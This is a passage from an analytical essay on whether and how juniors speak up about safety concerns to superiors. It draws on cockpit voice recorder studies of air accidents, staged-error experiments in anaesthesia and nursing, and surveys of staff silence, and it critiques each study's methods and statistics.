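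How often engineers object affects how a manager should react. Suppose engineers object before 20 launches in every 100, and one of those 20 ends in disaster. Nineteen of the 20 objections will look like false alarms, and a manager who goes by experience will learn to discount them. Launching over an objection would still be wrong, because avoiding a one in 20 chance of killing a crew justifies many delays. But if engineers objected before nearly every launch, an objection would barely help a manager decide which flight to stop.

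Successful warnings are also missing from the record. On 27 January the launch team postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds, and no commission has ever examined that decision. If Kilminster had come back on the line that night and still recommended against launching, the shuttle would probably have flown later in the week in milder weather. Thiokol's handwritten charts would have gone into a file, and somebody at Marshall might well have remembered the episode as a contractor holding up a launch without any data.

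## What cockpit recordings show

Air accident investigators, unlike the Rogers Commission, usually have a recording of what people said. Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder, which stores at least the last half hour of cockpit sound in a case that can survive a crash.

### Juniors who hint

The usual account of crew error was that a junior pilot saw the problem and either kept quiet or only hinted at it. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part. It found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them, meaning that one pilot made a mistake and the others either didn't catch it or didn't contest it.

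That figure combines failures to notice a danger with failures to speak up about it. In 1995 an airliner hit trees on its approach to Hartford, Connecticut, and the NTSB wrote that the first officer could have warned the captain sooner if he had been watching his instruments. He was slow to notice the danger, which assertiveness training does not address.

*Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986), a study for NASA by Goguen, Linde and Murphy, looked at how crews spoke when the junior did notice a problem. It scored remarks in accident transcripts for mitigation, meaning how far the speaker softened them. Subordinates softened their speech more than captains did. Captains were less likely to agree to softened suggestions, and softened attempts to raise a new topic often failed. All crew members spoke more bluntly once they recognised a problem or an emergency. A first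 officer who is only half sure that something is wrong will therefore hint, and the captain may take the hint as small talk.

Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, psychologists who worked with NASA, gave airline pilots written scenarios and asked what they would say to the other pilot. With a thunderstorm ahead, for example, a pilot can order a turn, say "we need to turn", suggest turning, ask which way the other pilot would like to go, or remark that the storm looks nasty. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint. When asked which wordings worked best, pilots of both ranks preferred those that treated the problem as the whole crew's, such as "we need to turn", to bare orders or hints.

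### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in heavy snow, with ice on its wings. It hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 74 of the 79 people on board and four on the bridge. The crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off. Ice blocked the probes that measure engine pressure, so the gauges showed take-off power while the engines produced much less.

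The first officer, Roger Pettit, was flying. As they queued for the runway, he suggested checking the tops of the wings again, and the captain, Larry Wheaton, replied that they would be leaving in a minute. Once the aircraft started rolling, Pettit made six remarks in about 25 seconds.

| Pettit's remark | How direct it was | Wheaton's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "God, look at that thing" | A hint that doesn't name the problem | None |
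| "That don't seem right, does it?" | A question | None |
| "Ah, that's not right" | A flat statement | "Yes it is, there's eighty" |
| "Naw, I don't think that's right" | A contradiction, softened into an opinion | None |
| "Ah, maybe it is" | A retreat | "Hundred and twenty" |
| "I don't know" | Doubt | None; eight seconds later he called the speed after which they could no longer safely stop |

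Wheaton's numbers were airspeeds in knots, which did not answer a question about the engines. Pettit grew more direct about the problem with each of his first three remarks, then held his ground once before giving way. But he never said what he wanted done about it, and "let's stop" would have been a mild suggestion on Fischer and Orasanu's scale. The NTSB found that he had voiced concern four times during the take-off, and it named the captain's failure to abandon the take-off as one of the causes.

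Whether Pettit spoke up depends on the rule for counting warnings, as it did for the first officer of Flight 173.

### Warnings in nearly every accident

Noort, Reader and Gillespie suspected that researchers had exaggerated the problem of silence by relying on simulators, questionnaires and a few famous crashes. They describe the larger collection they built in *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (2021). They found 372 transcripts on three public websites and kept 172 after removing duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve and transcripts that weren't in English. The accidents date from 1962 to 2018 and killed 11,001 people, about 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over that period.

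The transcripts contain 14,128 turns, where a turn is everything one person says before somebody else speaks. Captains took 6,725 of them and their juniors, the first officers and flight engineers, took 7,403, so the captains did not dominate by speaking more often.

Research assistants marked a speaking turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern. Routine checklist calls didn't count. The assistants recorded all other turns as "not voice", because a transcript can't show that a pilot was worried and held back. They read the three turns after each warning and scored the response: 2 points for immediate action, 1 for spoken agreement, 0 for no response and minus 1 for disagreement.

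Crews gave at least one warning in 170 of the 172 accidents. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, whose crew had nothing to warn about because a bomb destroyed the plane in flight. On average, 14 per cent of a crew's speaking turns contained a warning. The share ranged from 1 per cent on Asiana 214, which hit a seawall in San Francisco in 2013, to 67 per cent on PSA 182.

Responses to warnings averaged 0.89, slightly below the score for spoken agreement. In 82 accidents the crew responded well to every warning, and in 33 they responded poorly at least twice. Junior crew members reportedly got worse responses than captains.

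Some of these crews did everything required under the older account. On SAS 751, the first officer reported the engine trouble at once and asked to return to the airport, but the engines had already taken in ice from the wings and nobody could fix them. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but they ran out of time and 24 people died. Other cases fit the older account better, except that the listener failed rather than the speaker. In 1974, the first officer of TWA 514 said, "I hate the altitude jumping around", and complained again later. The captain was trying to see the ground and didn't pursue it, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

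In accidents where listening was poorer, there were fewer warnings from the crew as a whole and from juniors in particular. The link was weak, with differences in listening accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in warnings between accidents. The calculation also uses one average per accident, so it can't show that juniors fell silent after a captain dismissed them. It could equally be that worried, talkative crews both warn more and respond more. Experiments can separate these explanations better than recordings.

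### What counts as a warning

The finding that 170 of 172 crews gave a warning is compatible with the NTSB's finding of poor monitoring or challenging in 31 of 37 accidents. For example, Noort and colleagues would count Pettit's remarks as safety voice, but an investigator could still fault him for not challenging the captain clearly enough.

Noort and colleagues also count warnings that came too late. Their example of an immediate response, which earned the top score, comes from United 173, the flight that ran out of fuel near Portland. The captain says they can't make Troutdale, another airport nearby. The first officer says, "We can't make anything", and the captain tells him to declare a mayday. By then the engines were flaming out, and the warning came much too late to save the aircraft.

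The coding was also imprecise. The researchers checked agreement between coders on two transcripts, totalling 291 turns, and got 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They call this good, but the uncertainty range is 0.53 to 0.71, and the lower end is only moderate agreement. Small errors matter because a single marked turn is enough to put an accident among the 170, and the average transcript has about 82 turns by the flight crew. If coders wrongly marked even 5 per cent of harmless turns at random, they would find at least one "warning" in about 98 per cent of crews that had never given any. The true error rate is unknown. The quoted examples show that many of the warnings were real, but the near-perfect total is much less reliable than it looks.

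Noort and colleagues also compared their total with earlier research in which people raised about 44 per cent of their concerns, but the two figures measure different things. A first officer who has five concerns and mentions one has raised 20 per cent of them, but his flight still counts as one on which the crew spoke up.

*A context for error* (Nevile and Walker, 2005) points out that cockpit transcripts usually give the speaker, the time and the words, but seldom how anyone said them. Nevile, a linguist, and Walker, an accident investigator, went back to the recording from a small cargo jet that crashed near Alice Springs, Australia, in 1995. On a practice approach at night, the captain asked his co-pilot to set the minimum height. The co-pilot set 2,300 feet instead of 3,100, the captain acknowledged it, and the aircraft levelled off at 2,250 and struck the top of a mountain range.

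Neither pilot saw a danger, so there was no concern to withhold. But on the recording both men sometimes spoke at once, the co-pilot was sometimes silent after the captain had spoken, and the captain made repeated corrections. Nevile and Walker argue that this way of talking made the mistake more likely and harder to catch. If so, a domineering captain can do harm well before anyone has a warning to give, and counting warnings would not detect it.

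### No safe flights

Like the shuttle inquiries, the collection covers only flights that ended in an accident, so it leaves out the warnings that worked. Suppose that 10,000 crews meet a serious hazard and 9,990 of them speak up. Speaking up saves nine in ten of those crews, while the ten silent crews all crash. Warnings would then appear in 999 of the 1,009 crash transcripts, or 99 per cent, even though warnings had prevented almost 9,000 accidents.

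So the study can't show that speaking up does little good, and Noort and colleagues say their conclusions don't carry over to normal flights. But it does suggest that crews probably rarely stay completely silent in the face of an obvious danger. If silence makes a crash more likely, silent crews should be more common among crews that crash than among all crews that meet a hazard, and they are rare even among crews that crash. This leaves open how often crews speak too late, too vaguely or about the wrong thing.

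Noort and colleagues would like to add recordings of routine flights to the collection, but airlines guard them closely, and the recorder normally overwrites them.

### After CRM

The researchers expected crews to speak up more once airlines adopted crew resource management, and used 1981 as the dividing line. Instead, warnings fell as a share of conversation by about 0.7 percentage points a year, and the year of the accident accounted for a quarter of the variation in that share. Listening appeared to improve.

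Noort and colleagues offer two explanations. Captains who listen the first time don't need to hear a warning again, and crews who handle warnings well may avoid the accident and so never enter the collection. The first is hard to reconcile with their finding that better listening was associated with more warnings. The second is plausible but can't be tested without data from the flights that avoided accidents.

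Part of the fall may also come from longer recordings. *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reports that older recorders typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those made since the early 2000s keep 120. A longer recording includes more ordinary conversation, which lowers the share of turns with a warning even if the crew warns just as often. The recording from Asiana 214, which had the lowest share of all, runs 125 minutes. But longer recordings can't explain a fall before 2000, and published transcripts often cover only part of a recording.

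A more basic problem with the evidence for better listening is that the reported statistics don't match. The paper gives an F statistic of 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom, and a p-value below 0.001. That F would give a p-value of about 0.2, which is no evidence of a change. The reported effect size, 19 per cent of the variation, would fit the small p-value, so the F may be a misprint. The paper also gives identical figures for the trend over the years and for the comparison before and after 1981, which suggests another slip. The statistics for the finding that juniors got worse responses than captains have the same kind of mismatch. The data are public, so rerunning the tests could settle this.

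Even if listening did improve after 1981, the training may not be the reason. Airlines introduced it at different times, some of them many years later, so not all crews after 1981 had been trained. Aircraft, warning systems and crew sizes also changed in the same decades.

### Power distance in the cockpit

Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularized a cultural version of the older account, with Korean Air as the main example. Gladwell argued that first officers from cultures that expect deference hint when they should speak plainly. Noort and colleagues tested the general idea by giving each airline its country's score on the Power Distance Index, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Scores in their sample ranged from 11 to 104.

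Juniors spoke up less where power distance was high. A gap of 50 points, about half the scale, cut the odds that a junior's turn contained a warning by roughly a third. South Korea scores 60 and the United States 40, so by the same formula the odds for a junior at a Korean airline are only about 15 per cent lower than at an American one. Captains gave more warnings where power distance was high, so these cockpits weren't quieter about danger overall.

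More surprisingly, the data don't show that captains in high power distance countries responded any worse to juniors' warnings. First officers there who expect a rebuff may be wrong about their captains. Alternatively, juniors in those countries may speak up only when the danger is too obvious to ignore, and Noort and colleagues suggest something similar.

Since 1981, warnings have fallen and listening has improved only in countries with low power distance. That would make sense if courses designed in the United States assume habits that American pilots already have. Noort and colleagues conclude that airlines should adapt the training to local culture, but the evidence for this is thin. More than half of the transcripts involve American aircraft or airspace, which leaves few accidents for each of the other countries. The power distance score is for the country where the airline is registered.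 The researchers couldn't establish the pilots' nationalities, and many airlines hire foreign crews.

### Six ways to respond

Noort and colleagues scored disagreement as the worst response to someone speaking up, worse than ignoring them. Pandolfo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, now think this is a mistake. When a bird strike shut down both engines of US Airways 1549 in 2009, a controller offered the captain a runway. The captain listened to the offer but had a good reason to reject it. He answered "unable" and landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

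Pandolfo and colleagues analysed 45 incidents, of which 15 involved deaths, 15 involved damage but no deaths, and 15 were near misses. They found 172 warnings and sorted the replies into six categories, based on whether the listener engaged with what the speaker had said.

| Response | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on the warning | A controller sees Virgin Australia 669 taking off on the wrong runway and shouts "stop", and the crew stops |
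| Declining | Considers the request and turns it down | The captain of US Airways 1549 refuses a runway he can't reach |
| Questioning | Checks what the speaker said or meant | The first officer of Delta 191 reports lightning, and the captain asks "What?" |
| Elaborating | Adds information or interprets the problem | The crew of UPS 1307 discuss a smell of burning wood and trace it to the cargo |
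| Dismissing | Ignores the warning or brushes it aside | The crew of Kalitta 808 warn of a stall, and the captain says, "I got it, back off" |
| Token listening | Agrees but does something else | The pilot of a small Cessna confirms that he is climbing while he continues to descend |

In their view, listening prevents harm when it gives the team a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Crew members can also agree on a picture that is wrong. On Air New Zealand 901, a sightseeing flight over Antarctica in 1979, the first officer asked where Mount Erebus was. The guide on board told him it was 20 or 25 miles to the left, and the flight engineer agreed. The mountain was straight ahead, and they flew into it. In 2001 a Japanese controller confused two airliners and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew descended despite an instruction to climb from their collision-warning system, and the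 aircraft nearly collided.

A warning that fails at first can still succeed if the speaker repeats it more urgently or somebody else takes it up. In 1999 United 1448 got lost in thick fog after landing and strayed onto a runway. Its crew told the controller several times that they might be in the wrong place. She thought they were elsewhere, cleared a FedEx aircraft that passed close above them, and told them, "please don't talk I have other things I need to do". Then she cleared US Air 2998 for take-off. Its crew had heard the exchange on the radio and refused, saying they would "stay clear of all runways" until somebody had worked out what was going on. The controller complained on the radio, but then began asking United 1448 where it was. The US Air crew's refusal to take off was harder to ignore than another report from the lost crew, who could only describe their position.

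Most of the near misses in the study come from recordings of air traffic control radio, because cockpit recorders usually overwrite their audio after a safe landing. The radio recordings include what pilots and controllers said to one another but not what a first officer said to his captain. Pandolfo and colleagues also count a controller's order to turn as a warning. Their successful examples therefore tend to involve people whose job is to give instructions, and provide little evidence of how a junior pilot can get a reluctant captain to listen.

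### Coding with hindsight

In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie turned the six categories into a coding manual called EARS. They refined it on 40 transcripts, then had three coders apply it to 110 new ones. Agreement was 0.77 on a strict measure and 0.87 on the measure that Noort and colleagues used, a clear improvement on 0.62. A fourth coder, who had not helped develop the manual, did about as well. But the coders applied EARS to warnings that somebody had already marked, so these figures don't measure agreement about what counts as a warning.

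The manual is least reliable on the distinction that matters most, whether a listener really considered a warning. If he did but still didn't act on it, the response is coded as declining, which counts as good listening. If he didn't, it is coded as dismissing or token listening, which count as bad. Coders differed noticeably on all three categories, each of which appeared fewer than 100 times. Wheaton's "Yes it is" could be good or bad listening, since nobody knows whether he looked at the engine gauges before he said it.

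Coders sometimes need to know how a flight ended to classify what its crew said. In 1962 a controller told a South African DC-4 to descend to 3,500 feet, and its crew replied that they were descending. They then reported that they were at 4,000 feet and descending, and hit another aircraft at that height. Pandolfo and colleagues classify the reply as token listening. But a crew descending to 3,500 feet has to pass through 4,000, and if the two aircraft had missed each other, the same reply would look like prompt compliance. The coders also counted only warnings about the eventual cause of the incident, so they left out false alarms and worries about other things.

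### Listening and severity

The largest analysis so far is *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics that used EARS to code 412 incidents and tested whether better listening made the outcome less severe. Pandolfo reports that it did, by restoring the crew's understanding of the situation after it had broken down. Unlike the 172 accidents, these incidents include near misses, so researchers can compare warnings that failed with warnings that worked.

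The result is hard to weigh for now because the thesis abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the university has closed the full text until February 2028. Some of the things that affect an incident's severity also affect how well crews listen. A crew with a small fault and ten minutes to spare has time to ask questions and discuss the answers, and would probably have survived anyway. A crew that stalls near the ground has no time for that and little chance of surviving. If severe incidents come mainly from cockpit recorders and mild ones from the radio, as in the study of 45, some of the difference may also come from the type of recording.

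## Experiments on challenging a superior

Experiments can test whether a superior's manner discourages juniors from objecting. A cockpit recording can't show whether a brusque captain silenced his first officer, because nobody can rerun the flight with a friendlier captain. In the usual experiment, an actor plays a senior colleague and makes a planned mistake in front of a junior, who believes the exercise is about something else. Observers score whether the junior objects and how firmly, often from video. Researchers can change one feature of the scene, such as the senior's manner, and randomly assign juniors to each version to see whether the change affects how many object.

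### Orders by telephone

In the best-known early experiment, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a "Dr Smith" telephoned 22 nurses on night duty on real hospital wards. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the procedure. Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, asked each of them to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 milligrams, although the label set a daily maximum of 10. Hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, but Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set off to give the pills, which were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped them.

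Rank and Jacobson tried a variation in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses, using the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses were familiar with. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of them made preparations to give the drug.

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so nobody can say which one mattered. JoVE, a publisher of videos about experiments, stresses the conversations with colleagues. The familiar drug is at least as likely an explanation, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order for herself. The familiar doctor is the least likely explanation, because a nurse who will see him again has more reason to avoid annoying him.

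Hofling's interviews suggest that "obedience" only loosely describes what his nurses did. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they had no concern to raise. The others had noticed but dismissed the concern because they assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

Hofling also described the call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. These were not the nurses who received the call, most were students, and they had no impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison doesn't measure how far a given nurse overestimates her willingness to refuse. It is still a reason to prefer observing what people do to asking what they would do.

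### Staged errors in anaesthesia

Most later experiments use a simulated operating theatre, with a mannequin as the patient and a working monitor. Anaesthesia suits these experiments because a trainee and a consultant work side by side, and a mistake with the patient's breathing can kill within minutes.

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested 49 anaesthesia trainees at two Canadian universities. They told the trainees that the study was about teamwork and that the consultant, who was really an actor, had just joined the staff and would soon work with them. During the crisis the consultant ordered a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused one. Some trainees worked in a formal team where rank counted, and others in a friendly team with little hierarchy. Most trainees in both settings gave the blood.

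The researchers scored the trainees' objections on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, which runs from saying nothing, through questions and suggestions, to a direct challenge. The typical score was no higher in the friendly team. Experience made more difference. Final-year trainees challenged effectively, while second-year trainees tended to ask one question or state one objection and then stop.

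Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, varied only the consultant's manner. They put 34 trainees through an airway crisis with an actor playing the consultant, who made clearly wrong decisions and behaved either hierarchically or inclusively. They found no significant difference in how well the two groups challenged him.

The senior's sex did seem to affect how often people challenged them. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, asked respiratory therapists, who specialise in helping patients breathe, to assist an anaesthetist played by either a male or a female actor. The patient's airway was blocked and the anaesthetist kept making wrong decisions. The therapists challenged the woman a median of 11 times and the man a median of 4 times. They may have felt that a woman was easier to contradict, which would help her patients when she is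 wrong but hinder her when she is right. The comparison also depends on the actors being alike in everything but sex, which is hard to arrange. The number of challenges measures persistence rather than success, since a senior who listened to the first challenge would not have needed more.

Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, found juniors less timid than Sydor and colleagues had. Trainees in their first or second year of anaesthetics faced an unexpectedly difficult airway and a consultant who made a scripted error. They challenged him effectively, and the second-year trainees did so faster and better. The most effective trainees stated the problem clearly and briefly, asked for the consultant's reasoning, and used gestures to get his attention.

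### The doctor who would not stop

In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed description of what juniors do during a staged error. They told 60 students at a Canadian technical institute that the research was about personality and learning. Each student went alone into a room where a senior doctor was trying and failing to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The doctor, an actor with an earpiece, brushed off every question and offer of help, and on an instructor's cue he said, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here".

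The researchers dropped one student, who had a psychology degree and had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Of the other 59, 38 challenged the doctor directly, for example by saying that he had to stop or that they were going to take over the patient's breathing. Nearly all the students read the falling oxygen level aloud. The 21 who did not challenge the doctor did so five times on average and also made an average of four suggestions or questions, more than the students who challenged him. In some early sessions an unsure actor held the instruments wrongly, and one student asked, "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?" but never told him to stop.

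Almost all of these students spoke up if any expressed concern counts, which is the rule Noort, Reader and Gillespie applied to cockpit transcripts. Violato and colleagues counted only direct challenges, because a senior can easily dismiss a question, and more than a third of the students did not make one.

Half of the sessions included a second actor, who played the patient's distraught sister and asked the student and the doctor questions. The researchers expected the distraction to make a challenge less likely, but 25 of the 29 students who met the sister challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of the 30 who didn't. Nearly all of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students, of whom 17 of 20 challenged him with the sister there and 6 of 20 without her. Most of the paramedic students challenged him either way. The sister may have made students less willing to leave the emergency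 to the doctor, and she was a second person in the room who was visibly worried. If so, the experiment tested the effect of an ally more than the effect of distraction.

All 21 students who held back had heard the doctor claim responsibility, and a few moved away from the bed when he did. This does not show that his claim silenced them, because ten other students challenged him before he could finish making it, so any student who waited was bound to hear it. Of the 49 who heard it, 28 went on to challenge him, and some answered that they were responsible for the patient too. JoVE reports that Krackow and Blass found in 1995 that nurses who had refused a doctor's order felt more responsible than those who had obeyed. Feeling responsible may have led the nurses to refuse, or they may have remembered feeling responsible because they had refused.

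The instructors aimed to end each session after about two minutes, so a student who would have stepped in during the third minute counts as having obeyed. For a patient without oxygen, though, the third minute would be very late to step in.

### Walking the Plank

In most staged-error experiments, researchers can't tell whether a junior who says nothing is hiding a concern or never had one. Violato and colleagues judged from the videos that every student had realised something was wrong, but Hofling's interviews show how mistaken such a judgement can be. In *Walking the Plank* (2019), Noort, Reader and Gillespie designed a laboratory task that measures both whether people are concerned and whether they speak up.

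The researchers invited people to a study of creativity. Each participant had five minutes to think of uses for a plank and four blocks of wood. A note said that the plank could carry at most 45 kilograms, and a broken plank lay in the room. The plank could actually hold at least 125 kilograms. A research assistant then asked the participant to try out ideas that a previous participant had supposedly suggested, including a bench. The two of them laid the plank across two chairs, and the assistant either prepared to sit on it or asked the participant to sit on it. A control group did the same without the warning about weight.

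The researchers wanted a hazard that participants could address only by speaking, so that observers could take silence to mean a participant had not addressed it. They had considered other dangers, including loose electrical wiring, but a participant could have dealt with the wiring by pulling out the plug.

In the control group 20 per cent objected, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read the warning. Noort and colleagues describe people who read the warning as 2.76 times more likely to object, but this appears to be an odds ratio, and the share who objected only doubled. A questionnaire afterwards asked participants how much weight they thought the plank could bear. The researchers compared the answers with participants' body weights to sort the 62 people who had seen the warning into four groups.

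| | Thought the plank would break | Thought it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Objected | 21 | 4 |
| Said nothing | 29 | 8 |

Of the 37 people who stayed silent, 29 apparently expected the plank to break, while the other eight had nothing to report. An ordinary staged-error experiment would not distinguish these two groups. Four people objected without expecting the plank to break, and they may just have been careful.

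Surprisingly, expecting the plank to break made little difference. Of the participants who expected it to, 42 per cent objected, against 33 per cent of those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. This is probably because the measure was flawed. It used the participant's own weight even when the assistant was about to sit down. Participants might also have expected the plank to snap but thought a drop from chair height would be funny rather than dangerous.

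The researchers changed the task in two further studies, with 69 and 75 people. They asked participants directly whether they had been concerned, and by the third study the assistant was walking across the plank as a footbridge with a stated limit of 30 kilograms. With these changes, how risky the walk seemed did affect how people spoke up. People's own reports of whether they had spoken up did not match what the observers saw. This is better evidence against relying on self-reports than Hofling's questionnaire, because the same people supplied both the report and the behaviour.

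By 2020 Noort had run twelve experiments with a total of 1,222 people. According to *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice*, once researchers know that someone is concerned, they can measure silence by how much the person says about the danger, with a vague remark counting as partial silence. The data paper *Sounds of silence* describes a version that varied how much the instructions drew attention to the hazard, their wording about responsibility, and whether the assistant encouraged participants to speak. A computer assigned the first two at random. Encouragement depended on the participant's timeslot, and the assistant gave it in person, so the assistant's expectations could more easily have influenced that part of the experiment.

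The plank task involves almost no hierarchy. The research assistant is a stranger with no power over participants beyond the politeness people owe someone running a study. If more than half of the people who expected an accident said nothing to a stranger, fear of the boss can't fully explain why people stay silent.

### Whether the senior's manner matters

Friedman and colleagues found that participants challenged an inclusive consultant no better than a hierarchical one, and Sydor and colleagues found much the same for whole teams. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) got a very different result in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*. They randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them and later made a mistake. Eighty-two per cent of the encouraged students spoke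 up, compared with 30 per cent of the discouraged ones.

Small samples explain part of the conflict. Suppose that 40 per cent of trainees would object to a haughty senior and 60 per cent to a friendly one, a useful difference in a hospital. A trial with 17 people in each group, roughly the size of Friedman and colleagues', would miss that difference about four times in five. But if good manners raised objections from 30 to 82 per cent in every setting, a trial of that size would detect the effect about nine times in ten. The two null results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect of manner among anaesthesia trainees, but an effect as large as that of the surgeon's manner is unlikely.

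The errors were also of different kinds. Sydor and colleagues' trainees were supposed to challenge an order to transfuse a patient who had refused blood and might die without it. A trainee could follow the order believing it would save the patient's life. This tests whether people will defend a patient's autonomy against a senior, which is not quite the same as warning of physical harm. Friedman and colleagues' airway crisis is the better test of whether people will raise a safety concern, though the experiment had the fewest participants.

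How obvious the error is may matter most. A trainee anaesthetist who sees the oxygen level fall knows the patient is in trouble, however friendly the consultant is. A medical student watching a surgeon is much less sure what a mistake looks like, and encouragement may make him more willing to ask a question that could turn out to be foolish. Noort and colleagues point out that the surgical trial didn't measure whether students were concerned, so some of those who said nothing may have missed the error. The trial also had no neutral surgeon, so the gap could come from encouragement making students more likely to speak, discouragement making them less likely to, or both.

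On this reading, a leader's manner matters most when juniors are unsure of themselves, and less when the danger is obvious. I find this more convincing than the view that one side is wrong, but it is an explanation after the fact. Testing it properly would take a trial with a few hundred participants that varied both the surgeon's manner and how obvious the error was.

Studies without random assignment tend to suggest that a superior's manner affects whether people speak up. Simply Psychology describes a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 children's resuscitation teams a wrong drug order. Of these, 24 followed it, and teams were more likely to do so when his demeanour was more hierarchical. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We Can Do It!*, analysed the language of doctors leading medical teams through emergencies. Junior doctors,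 who shared the leaders' profession, spoke up more when leaders said "we". Nurses responded more to being explicitly invited to contribute and thanked when they did. But the leaders chose their own words, and they may well have talked more warmly to teams that were already speaking up.

Krenz, Burtscher and colleagues (2020), in *Nurses' voice*, used videos of 39 simulated emergencies at a large Swiss hospital to study when nurses spoke up. They gave each team a hierarchy score of one point for every junior doctor present and two for every consultant. Nurses in teams with more doctors made as many suggestions and raised as many doubts, but started later, by roughly half a minute for each point. They also started later when one person gave most of the directions. Half a minute is a long time for a patient who isn't breathing, and a study that counted only whether people spoke would not detect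 the delay.

The delay is not a fully reliable measure of hesitation. In 28 of the 81 timed phases, no nurse spoke up, and the researchers recorded the length of the whole phase as the delay. A long phase in which nurses had nothing to add therefore counts as a long hesitation. Consultants also tended to arrive when something had gone wrong, so the nurses may have been busy.

Another possible explanation for the null results is that a few minutes of friendliness can't undo years of training. Sydor's colleagues interviewed most of the trainees after the transfusion scenario, and the trainees described learning deference from the start of medical school and avoiding conflict to get through residency. Trainees who have learned that consultants punish people for contradicting them have little reason to trust a new consultant who seems nice.

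### Mannequins, actors and careers

A junior who contradicts an actor in a simulation risks very little. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, ran a scenario with eight trainee obstetricians in which the supervising doctor refused to order an urgent caesarean. One trainee said afterwards that speaking up on a real ward could affect their chances of a job. In the simulation, the supervisor was played by a slightly more senior trainee whom the participants already knew and who had no say over their careers. Sydor and colleagues tried to recreate the risk by telling trainees that they would soon work with the consultant. Most experiments do nothing similar, so they probably overstate how readily people object to someone who will write their reference.

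However, people may be less willing to challenge a superior in a simulation because no real patient is at risk. Another of Garber and colleagues' trainees said, "I couldn't watch a baby die", but a person who would defy a consultant to save a baby may not do so for a mannequin. Simulations also remove the people a worried junior would normally turn to, whereas Rank and Jacobson's nurses could ask their colleagues. One trainee said that on a real ward they would have brought in the charge nurse, the senior nurse who runs the ward, but nobody was playing that part.

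Nobody knows how these errors balance out. Most of the trainees in the transfusion study thought they would have acted the same way with a real patient, but in both Hofling's study and Noort's, what people said about themselves poorly predicted their behaviour.

Participants in a simulation also expect something to go wrong, because something always does. The students in Violato and colleagues' study had practised speaking up in class about three weeks earlier, and at the end of a session a few said they realised they had needed to make a direct challenge to finish it. On an ordinary night shift, a junior has no cue that it is time to speak up, and most of the senior's odd decisions turn out to have a reason.

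The seniors can be unrealistic as well. In many staged errors, an actor plays a senior who ignores everything, which keeps the test clean, but such colleagues are rare. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, practising obstetricians played the senior and committed five scripted errors, such as answering an urgent call late or misjudging the position of the baby. The researchers told them to behave as they might on a "bad night" and not to bully anyone. A tired, distracted doctor is probably a more common danger than a bullying one, and a junior might hesitate to challenge a tired senior out of sympathy as much as fear.

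All these experiments involve concerns raised in the moment, and most last only minutes. Boisjoly wrote his memo about the O-rings six months before Challenger's last launch. To stage a concern that lasted that long, a researcher would have to deceive participants for half a year, and those participants would need to have real jobs to lose.

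## Surveys and interviews on why staff stay silent

Surveys and interviews cover staff whom experiments leave out, those with real careers who will keep working under the same superiors. Researchers can also use them to study concerns that lasted for months. But the findings are limited by what people noticed, remember and are willing to admit.

### How often people stay silent

Drawing on earlier research, Noort, Reader and Gillespie estimated that people voice about 44 per cent of their safety concerns. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline pilots and cabin crew, who said they had stayed silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up.

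Silence was most common among first officers and among pursers, the senior flight attendants who run the cabin. Neither group is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but both deal directly with the captain. This may explain their silence better than low rank does, since a junior flight attendant can take a worry to the purser instead.

Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, questioned trainees in medicine, nursing and psychology, mostly in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 88.3 per cent had been concerned about patient safety in the past four weeks. In that time, 37.9 per cent had kept quiet at least once about a risky situation, and 27.8 per cent had withheld information that could have prevented an incident.

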